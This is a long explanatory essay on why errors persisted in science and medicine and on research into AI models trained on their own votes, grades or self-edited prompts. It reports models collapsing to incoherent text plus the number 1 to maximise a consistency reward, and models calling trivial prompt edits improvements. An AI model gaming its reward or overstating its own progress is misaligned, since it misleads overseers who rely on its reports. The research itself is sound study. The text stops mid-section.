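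Some jumps have no known cause. Before 1973, six measurements of a quantity that describes a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains why.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. In a small additional set of physical constants, 7.8% of pairs of measurements differed by more than five times their combined standard error. If errors were normally distributed, only about 6 pairs in 10 million would differ that much. Newton's gravitational constant, which is hard to measure, accounts for part of the excess.

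Bailey also found that physics measurements published around the same time agreed more closely, which suggests that the physicists shared expectations or methods. He found no such pattern in medicine. In studies where many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results, 12% of pairs of results differed by more than five standard errors, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. The quantities were different, so this isn't a clean test of bias, but it is what we would expect if knowing the accepted value made people less likely to publish results far from it.

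*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) describes stronger evidence from a study of four quantities in nuclear and particle physics. The study compared each measurement with the average published before it and with the value physicists accepted later. By a standard measure, the misfit was about half as large for the earlier averages as for the later values. The physicists who did the study said they couldn't be sure that bias was the cause.

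The gradual movement that Feynman described appears in some tables of particle properties. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* reports that certain values have changed a great deal over time, but never by more than one standard deviation at once. Each new result can correct the accepted value a little without seeming to contradict it.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

Before 1923, estimates of the number of human chromosomes ranged from 8 to 64, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. Chromosomes were hard to count because they are tiny, colourless without dye, and usually tangled together. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter counted them in dividing cells from human testes and settled on 48. The correct number is 46. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, attributes the difference to a narrow point in one pair of chromosomes that made it look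 like two pairs.

Most biologists accepted 48 as the number of human chromosomes for more than 30 years. In 1954, the cytologist L. Sachs wrote that the number "can now be considered as an established fact" (quoted in xefer's blog post *My Answer to Thaler's Question*, 2010).

By then biologists had a much better way to see chromosomes. In 1952, according to Memorial University's course notes, a technician in T. C. Hsu's laboratory accidentally washed some cells in distilled water instead of salt solution. The cells swelled and the chromosomes spread apart. But Hsu still reported 48 chromosomes. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan later thought that an excellent photograph of Hsu's fitted 46 better.

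Tjio and Levan, working in Lund, Sweden, improved Hsu's technique (*The Chromosome Number of Man*, 1956). They shortened the water treatment, which had blurred the chromosomes, and added colchicine, a drug that stops cells in the middle of dividing, when chromosomes are easiest to see. They counted 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 cells from four embryos. They ignored damaged cells with lower counts, but this can't have made their result too low, because leaving out low counts raises the average.

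After Tjio and Levan concluded that the number was 46, a colleague, Eva Hansen-Melander, told them about a study of human liver cells that her group had set aside the previous spring. The group had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and stopped because they couldn't find all 48. Their mistake was reasonable, because chromosomes can escape when someone squashes a cell onto a slide. A low count is therefore easy to blame on poor preparation, while a count of 48 would have raised no such doubt. Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes* says that other groups had also felt sure of 46 but had deferred to Painter's count of 48.

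### N-rays

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Jeng reports that about 100 French scientists and doctors wrote roughly 300 papers on the rays over the next three years. They studied the rays by looking for faint lines on white surfaces in dark rooms. Many other researchers saw nothing, but believers could say that the sceptics' eyes weren't sensitive enough. Anyone who stares at a white surface in the dark long enough will start to see spots and lines, so new observers could easily seem to confirm what they had read.

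The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot believed that an aluminium prism spread N-rays into a spectrum and that he could measure the positions of its lines. During a demonstration in the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism. The readings stayed the same, though real lines would have disappeared or moved. This test avoided the argument over eyesight, since Wood didn't need to see the rays himself. He published his account that year and most physicists lost interest, but some work in France continued until 1906.

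### Two treatments that outlived the evidence

Doctors used bloodletting against pneumonia long after they had reason to doubt it. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared patients bled in the first four days of the disease with similar patients bled later. The death rate was 76% higher in the early group. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett reported that he had treated 105 pneumonia patients in Edinburgh without bloodletting and none had died. When bloodletting was standard there, more than a third of such patients had died.

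Neither comparison was conclusive. Louis had no group of patients who were not bled, and Bennett's patients may have differed from earlier ones in other ways. Still, the differences they found were large enough to justify more tests. The historian John Harley Warner, whom Akerlof and Michaillat quote, found that doctors were unwilling to give up treatments that their own experience supported "on account of somebody else's numbers".

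Doctors' experience with bloodletting was misleading. If a third of the patients die, a doctor who bleeds everyone still sees two recover for each one who dies, and can credit the treatment for both. The doctor never sees what would have happened without it. Bloodletting declined over several generations, and no single experiment ended it. William Osler's influential textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1909, as did later editions as late as 1942.

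William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy in the United States in 1892 as a treatment for breast cancer. Surgeons removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes, because Halsted thought the cancer spread outward step by step. If the cancer returned, his theory implied that the patient had needed earlier or more extensive surgery, so recurrences didn't count as evidence against the operation.

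In 1961 George Crile of the Cleveland Clinic published figures for matched breast cancer patients, which showed that those who had smaller operations lived as long as those who had radical mastectomies. Seven years later, 86% of breast cancer operations were still radical mastectomies. When researchers began a trial that assigned patients to treatments at random, many cancer surgeons fought it. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal called such trials "scientific Russian roulette". The results, published in 1981, showed no difference in deaths, and the smaller operations left survivors in much better condition. Because of the random assignment, surgeons could no longer answer that Crile's patients had been healthier to begin with.

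### Genes for depression

Publication can also sustain an error, even when researchers do many studies. In a 2003 study of 847 young New Zealanders by Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues, stressful events seemed more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of a gene that affects serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The idea was plausible because common antidepressants also act on serotonin. Thousands of papers cited the study, and many researchers looked for similar effects in other "candidate genes" chosen in advance.

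Researchers could choose among many genes, kinds of stress and definitions of depression, which gave them many chances to find an effect by luck. In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed the first ten years of work on how such genes and people's circumstances combine to affect mental health. They found that 96% of first reports were positive, but only 27% of replication attempts were. Even 27% was probably too high, because the replications that found an effect tended to be smaller than those that didn't, as one would expect if researchers published small studies mainly when they succeeded.

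In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression, using data on up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes were. By then geneticists had stopped guessing which genes mattered and were searching the whole genome. They found that many genetic variants affect the risk of depression, each by an amount so tiny that the early studies had been much too small to detect it.

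### What broke the agreement

In most of these cases, someone already had evidence against the error years before the field gave it up.

| Error | Earlier evidence against it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Electron's charge too low | Little | X-ray method that didn't use the viscosity of air |
| Speed of light too low | Measurements from the 1920s | Radar surveys and new laboratory methods |
| 48 chromosomes | Hsu's photograph, liver cells in Lund | Clearer slides |
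| N-rays | Observers who saw nothing | Wood's removal of the prism |
| Bloodletting | Louis's and Bennett's figures | Gradual decline, no single test |
| Radical mastectomy | Crile's figures | Randomized trial |
| Genes for depression | Failed replications | Much larger samples |

More judgments of the same kind rarely helped. The 1936 oil-drop result was worse than Millikan's, and a surgeon who had done a thousand radical mastectomies knew no more about the alternatives than one who had done a hundred. Research on depression genes is a partial exception. Border and colleagues asked much the same question as earlier researchers, but their much larger samples gave them far more power to find an effect, and they reported on all 18 genes, whatever the result.

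Outsiders helped correct these errors, but they weren't essential. Wood was a visitor to Blondlot's laboratory and Aslakson was a surveyor, but Essen specialized in precise measurement and Bernard Fisher, who led the mastectomy trial, was a surgeon. It seems to have mattered more that people who held the accepted belief couldn't easily explain the new result away. Hsu's photograph could be read as showing either 46 or 48 chromosomes, but a clear count of 46 in 261 of 265 cells was much harder to dismiss.

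These cases became famous partly because the errors lasted a long time or ended dramatically. Historians have less reason to write about a mistake that a colleague caught the following week, so these cases probably make ordinary checking look less useful than it is.

Like Laudan's list of abandoned theories, the sample leaves out errors that nobody has found, so it can't show what share of errors these methods catch. For example, a list of great scientific mistakes compiled in 1954 would not have included the chromosome count.

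## What happens when a model is trained on its own agreement

Outside evidence ended most of those errors in measurement and medicine, but developers can train an AI model without such evidence, even on questions that have right answers. The model answers each question several times, and training makes some answers more likely based on how the model grades them or how often they agree. This training signal is called an intrinsic reward because it comes only from the model's own outputs or confidence.

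In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model using its own grades of its answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and graded them out of five. Yuan and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst and trained the model to favour the better one. The trained model then wrote and graded the next set of answers.

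| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average length of answers (first model = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The model became a slightly better judge without further training in grading, an encouraging sign that such a loop can improve its own judgment. But GPT-4 decided which answers won, and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. On the mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong, the model got slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge, and expected the gains to level off.

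*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that win rates fell in the third round, both for its own method and for a model that graded itself. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found one reason such loops stop improving. They ran four rounds on a smaller Llama model and had an outside model score the answers. The quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of the original. Each training update combines a change that makes the chosen answer more likely with one that makes the rejected answer less likely. If the two answers are nearly alike, these changes nearly cancel and the model stops learning.

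The gap between chosen and rejected answers can close whether both are good or both are bad. Wang and colleagues kept it open by taking many of the rejected answers from the original model and some of the chosen ones from a temporary model trained a step ahead. With about the same amount of computing, their model won 29.4% of its comparisons on a standard test, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The ordinary loop had therefore slowed down while the model could still have learned to give better answers.

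### Two proofs about where the loop ends

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. In its setup, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so likelier answers earn higher rewards.

They measure how poor the start is by κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that answer always has a 50% chance, κ is 2. If it has a 1% chance, κ is 100. A round "fails" on a question if the model's top answer still has a probability of one half or less. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single round fails at a rate of at least about √(κ/n), where n is the number of samples, leaving aside logarithmic factors and the variety of models that training could produce. With more rounds the outlook improves. After T rounds, the failure rate is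 at most on the order of

(1/√n) · [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where c is the lowest probability that the model ever gives its top answer. The formula leaves out a factor that depends on how far the top answer leads the runner-up and on how much confidence counts as success. The starting point, κ, appears only in the second term. With 10,000 samples a round and c at 0.01, each extra round divides this term by about 3.3, so a poor start soon stops mattering.

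But "failure" here means only that the model isn't confident enough in its top answer, which may be wrong. A model that always answered 7 with complete certainty would have a κ of 1, the best possible start, and would never fail in this sense, even if 7 were wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their theorem guarantees that the model will come to agree with itself, and whether that helps depends on how often its top answers are right.

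He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied a reward based on votes. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns 1 point, while the others earn 0. An idealized round of training then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the current model)

where β sets the penalty for changing the model. The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If p is the probability of the majority answer before the round and p′ its probability afterwards, then

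p′ / (1 − p′) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

So each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same number, about 2.7 when β is 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 25% of the time. The table shows how these shares change under He and colleagues' reward and under Fu and colleagues' reward. If every answer has only one possible wording, the same idealized round with Fu and colleagues' reward amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling.

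| Rounds | Votes: leading wrong answer | Votes: right answer | Votes: other wrong answer | Log-probability: leading wrong answer | Log-probability: right answer | Log-probability: other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 73% | 25% | 2% |

Both rewards make the model nearly certain of the wrong answer, although the right one started only five points behind. If the right answer had started at 40%, it would have reached 93% by the same calculation. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because training makes the model more confident in answers it already favoured.

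The majority answer's share provably approaches 100% if each update increases it and the majority answer never changes. To test these assumptions, a model was trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 answers per step. The majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose to about 99% within 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different features of the starting point. Fu and colleagues show that initial uncertainty fades, while He and colleagues show that the initial favourite wins. Both happened in the loops that settled on 7, which started from different numbers but kept the same preference. He and colleagues' assumption that the majority never changes is most likely to hold when a model trains on one problem at a time, because in ordinary training, work on one problem can change the answers to another.

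### Early success, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried the voting method on a model specialized for mathematics, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and earned a reward for answers that matched the majority. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model, rewarding answers that matched the true solution. They tested both copies on competition problems that neither had trained on.

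For a while, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers. On two of the three sets of training problems, the model trained on votes reached nearly the same peak accuracy as the one trained on true answers, roughly double its starting accuracy. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, the accuracy of the model trained on votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

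After 1,200 steps, the model trained on votes answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1. This earns the highest possible reward, since identical answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward measures only consistency, so a model that gives every problem the same answer meets the training objective. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

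He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of intrinsic reward, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and the same DAPO problems. The model failed in different ways depending on the reward:

| Reward | What happened with long training |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| How far the model's word choices are from random guessing | Accuracy declined gradually |
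| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short |
| Certainty about each next word | Answers became repetitive |
| Average log-probability of the words used | Answers became repetitive |

Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favors short answers, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one. If the reward is instead an average over words, it favors repetition, because a word the model has just repeated is easy to predict. These failures come from details of the scoring, and scaling the reward for length might prevent the first. The decline under majority voting is harder to explain by such details.

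He and colleagues adjusted the randomness of the answers, the number of answers per problem, the size of each update and the penalty for changing the model. Nearly all settings eventually failed. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

Training was less stable with more votes per problem. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 with 16, but it stayed stable for a full pass with 8 or fewer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to earn the reward.

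Training the model on each of 25 problems separately changed whether its main answer was correct on only 3 of them, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it had started with.

Larger models did not last longer in these experiments. In He and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.7 billion parameters outlasted one with 4 billion from the same family, and one with 3 billion outlasted one with 8 billion. Shafayat and colleagues found that a model with 14 billion parameters also collapsed on DAPO. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so we can't infer from these results how the strongest current systems would behave.

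Earlier training made a bigger difference. He et al. compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters from the same family, one of which had already trained on worked solutions from a stronger model. The rewards for that model stayed more than 80% accurate throughout, while the other model's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200. This fits with sharpening, since a model whose most likely answers are usually right can improve more when training makes those answers even more likely.

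Among seven models, those that took longest to collapse also tended to gain the most from training on true answers. He et al. therefore suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where less than 1% of rewards match those the true answers would give. Someone without true answers would need another way to detect collapse.

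Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse by stopping training early. They held back about 170 DAPO problems with known answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked, which was also close to the best stopping point for the other tests. They also tried collecting all the votes from the original model before training and keeping them fixed. This worked about as well as collecting new votes during training and was much more stable. These fixed votes can still be wrong, but the model being trained can't change them by giving every problem the same answer.

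### Confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examined which errors in the reward do the most damage. If the majority answer is right, every answer gets the reward it deserves. If it is wrong, the answers that match it earn a reward they should not, and the right answers earn none. The share of mistaken rewards is then

(share of the majority answer) + (share of the right answer)

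In the example above, this share is 75% at the start, because 40% of the answers get too much reward and 35% get too little. After three rounds the model is more confident, but the share has risen to 97%, and nearly all the mistakes are rewards for wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately corrupted the rewards to find out which kind of reward error matters more. With the total amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Rewarding a wrong answer pushes the model toward the mistake, while failing to reward a right answer weakens the push toward it.

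Partial credit can reduce the error. Suppose each answer's reward is its share of the votes, so the answers in the example get 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The average error in the reward is then 0.45 instead of 0.75, because the right answer gets some credit. But the leading wrong answer still gets the largest reward.

### Progress that sharpening doesn't explain

If each problem were separate from the others, a model trained on its own votes could do no better than its initial votes. One clear exception comes from He and colleagues, who trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, without the solutions. Before training, the majority answer out of 1,024 was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, the model's individual answers were right 68.1% of the time on average, so training had changed some of the majority answers from wrong to right.

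Even training on wrong answers can help. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems for which the highest reward mostly went to wrong answers. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on the same two other problems, as it also had when trained on those two directly. It was probably already close to the right answers on them, and a general increase in confidence was enough to make it answer correctly.

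Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. With 32 or 128 problems, the model didn't collapse within 600 steps, but with 512 or more it did. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other sets of problems improved. They think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else, whereas training on thousands pushes it toward a general habit, such as always giving the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training on a small set also stops by itself, because once all the answers to each problem agree, they earn the same reward and the model can't learn any more from comparing them.

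*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why wrong votes often do so little harm. Each training update combines changes from many problems, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. In typical training, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem, and the other problems account for the rest.

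Wilson and colleagues calculated two updates from the same sets of answers, one based on votes and one based on the true answers, for five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how similar the updates' directions were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for a single problem. It rose as they combined more problems, and they estimated that it would approach 1 for all five models. In one training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

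This works because the errors mostly cancel. If 100 equally large errors point in unrelated directions, their total is only about 10 times as large as one of them, rather than the 100 times it would be if they all pointed the same way. What the problems have in common, such as the value of careful reasoning, pushes in the same direction each time, so its total can outweigh many unrelated errors.

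Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards. When they reversed up to 30% of the rewards at random, the update became weaker but kept its direction. When they reversed the same share by a rule applied to every problem, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update lost its direction. How often the votes are wrong therefore matters less than whether their errors are random or biased.

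The result also suggests how a loop can do well for hundreds of steps and then collapse. At first, the model makes different mistakes on different problems, and these largely cancel. If it starts to give the same answer to many problems, its mistakes push in the same direction and no longer cancel. This is only a likely explanation, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow a model through such a collapse. They warn that votes should fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions. They also found that training on true answers still ended ahead of training on votes, even though the two methods' updates pointed the same way at every stage they checked.

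They also expect trouble when a model returns to the same problems until its errors build up. The 32 problems with wrong votes in He et al. are a partial exception, because errors built up on those problems but didn't spread to the others.

### Checking with an easier question or another model

A model's own judgment can be more useful if checking an answer is easier than finding one. He et al. tested this with a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, then did the arithmetic to check it, and its verdict set the reward. The accuracy of these verdicts fell at around step 200, as the model began to produce wrong solutions that passed its check. Accuracy then recovered, and the model continued to solve more puzzles. The method did better than rewarding confidence, but it depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. A model not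 trained to follow instructions succeeded with only one of the two sets of checking instructions tested.

Comparing one model's answers with each other cannot reveal an error they all share, just as Regnault could not find a shared fault by comparing thermometers of a single type. Tan and colleagues instead trained several models together and based the reward on their combined answers. This did 6.2% better than the best method that relied on a single model's own reward, and came within 3.6% of training on true answers.

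*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares the two kinds of vote directly. On mathematics, a small model gained 4.5 points when its reward came from agreement among other models, and 1.5 points when it came from its own majority. A model with 7 billion parameters gained 8.5 points on a standard mathematics test with outside votes and 9.0 with its own, so outside votes gave no advantage there. The study did not measure how much these results vary between runs, and a half-point difference could easily be chance.

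In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) use a separate model differently, rewarding answers to which it assigns high probability. They argue that the model being trained can't earn this reward merely by agreeing with itself. That removes one cause of collapse, but an answer can be probable because it repeats a common mistake. If both models learned the mistake from similar text, the second model will reward it on every problem where it appears, and these errors don't cancel.

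## What happens when a model judges its own changes on open questions

Models trained on their own majority votes worked on mathematics problems, so researchers could check their answers. There are no right answers to check against when a model rewrites the instructions that guide its own behaviour. "Closer to the truth" is hard to define even for theories about the planets, and a model judging changes to its own instructions also has to decide what "better" means.

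In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models this task. Each model began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. It could draft a new prompt and test it by talking with a copy of itself that followed the draft. It then adopted the draft, rejected it, or ended the run by declaring that it had converged. The next round started from the latest adopted version, and most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

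Each model did three runs in each of three modes, for a total of 54 runs. In the first mode, the model was given no goal. In the second, it was told to make itself happier. In the third, it was told to make a better version of itself and could decide what "better" meant.

| Model | Runs that converged | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 72% | 14.1 |
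| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 4% | 2.8 |

The two Claude models always stopped, on average after about three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of that run, but in a typical round about 30% of its words were new. For version 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight-part outline, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called this "a genuine step forward".

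In one of the runs where it was asked to make itself happier, Gemini-3 Pro returned to an identity it had already dropped. It was "the Weaver" in version 14, "the Gardener" in version 15, a "Resonator" in version 16, and the Weaver again in version 19. It gave up the Weaver because a tapestry cannot grow, and the Gardener because looking after a garden seemed a burden. Each new version looked better than the one before, so there was never a reason to stop.

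Runs that converged could end in quite different places. Claude Sonnet's three happiness runs ended with prompts ranging from 8 to 203 words. The full text of the shortest is "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were slightly closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. This resembles sharpening, since the loop mostly brought out preferences the model already had.

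### Improvements that disappeared in a blind test

Stroganov then tested whether the models would still prefer their adopted versions if they didn't know which was which. The test covered 76 comparisons from the runs that asked for a better version. A model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one, and the same model judged which answer was better. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if the two verdicts agreed.

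| Model | New version better | Old version better | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In the blind test, GPT-5.1 chose its old version's answers more than twice as often as its new version's, although it had adopted every change as an improvement. Its prompts had grown from about 800 words to 2,400, and the older answers it chose were often shorter and more concrete. The changes may have made it worse by its own standards.

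There are too few comparisons to be sure whether the new versions were better or worse than the old ones. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen about 23% of the time. Most of the Claude models' wins came from comparing their first prompt with no prompt at all. Only six comparisons tested their later changes, and two came out better, two worse and two undecided.

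GPT-4o's result may have more to do with how it judges than with its prompts. It reversed its verdict on all 20 pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, while a judge tossing a coin would have reversed about half. GPT-4o was therefore choosing by position, which could have hidden small differences between the answers.

The model under test was also the judge in every comparison. Stroganov tried a second judge, but it was the same model without the old prompt. The test can therefore show that a model fails to recognise its own supposed improvements, but not whether the answers got better or worse.

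The models also took no account of chance. Stroganov searched all 631 notes in which they explained, evaluated or ended their changes in the improvement runs, and found no suggestion that a difference between two versions might be noise. No model repeated a test to check. If two prompts are equally good, the new one will win a single test about half the time, so a model that relies on such tests could report ten improvements in 20 rounds even if the prompt never got better.

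Other researchers have designed loops that avoid some of these problems. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues) chooses between prompts through many paired comparisons, which reduces noise, and makes more of them where the result would be most informative. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to compare each new version of an AI agent with its parent, so the judge can't change along with the versions it accepts. Neither method helps if the judge's standard for what is better is wrong.

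### Labels that fit together

A model may judge more accurately if its judgments have to fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used this idea to train models without any labels from people. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a model label statements as true or false and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

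α × Σ log P(each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The first part, weighted by α, is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. For example, the labels for "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" help predict each other, because both statements fit the model's concept of harmlessness. The second part penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same sum. Without this penalty, the model sometimes gave every statement the same label, much as models trained on majority votes ended up giving every problem the same answer.

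The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the model labels a new statement or reconsiders an old one based on the other labels, and the program repairs any contradictions. The program keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it move away from a poor set of labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

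Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels or on labels from people:

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (labels from people) | 68.0% |
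| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

Five people who tried the blog task were right only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would not have. It could also recover when all the initial labels were wrong, with accuracy on the misconceptions task falling only moderately. But it often got stuck when the search started with random labels on every statement.

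Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which they used to train the assistant. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't show that people would have found the two assistants equally good.

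The method failed when Wen and colleagues chose a standard that the model had no reason to use. They counted a poem as better than another if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than chance. Its labels could have been perfectly consistent with one another and still unrelated to whether a poem mentioned the sun.

### Finding politics instead of truth

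Labels can be coherent without being about truth. If a model labelled political statements by whether they were left-wing, each label would still be easy to predict from the others. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this kind of mistake happens.

They replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. The model labels some examples, uses those labels as a guide for labelling more, and repeats. They also tested probes, which look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. They trained some probes on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, before using them on harder ones.

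Canavan and colleagues had the model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When they added a remark that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, accuracy changed by less than 5 points when they added extra punctuation to a random solution, and by less than 2 points when they changed its tense. The researchers think the professor's opinion did more harm because it was more conspicuous to the model.

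The results were worse for political statements. With a prompt to identify factually correct statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Similarly, with a prompt to identify sexually explicit online comments, most methods produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better.

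Unbalanced examples also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to spot malicious computer commands using sets of examples in which 99% or 100% were safe. They measured how often each method rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 50%. No method trained on these examples scored above 75%. A probe trained only on easy questions scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

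The methods were also confident about questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments and measured how much of the variation in the methods' scores came from the mathematics. A method that was equally confident about both would get 50%, and one that was confident only about the mathematics would get close to 100%. Every method without access to the correct labels got less than 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

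Combining methods helped in some cases. Canavan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track the right feature. Some of these pools were the only methods that tracked accuracy more than politics on the political statements. Adding easy questions with known answers to a probe's training also helped sometimes, but no method did well on every test.

These tests used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and did not include internal coherence maximization, which might have done better. But the poems about the sun suggest that that method has the same basic weakness. A developer without correct labels would have trouble noticing such a failure, because labels based on politics can look just as consistent as labels based on truth.

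### Training on unreliable comparisons

Unreliable verdicts can do more damage when they change the model. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small models to stand in for people supervising work too hard for them. One small model wrote example answers, and a larger model learned to imitate them. A second small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the researchers trained the larger model on the second model's preferences.

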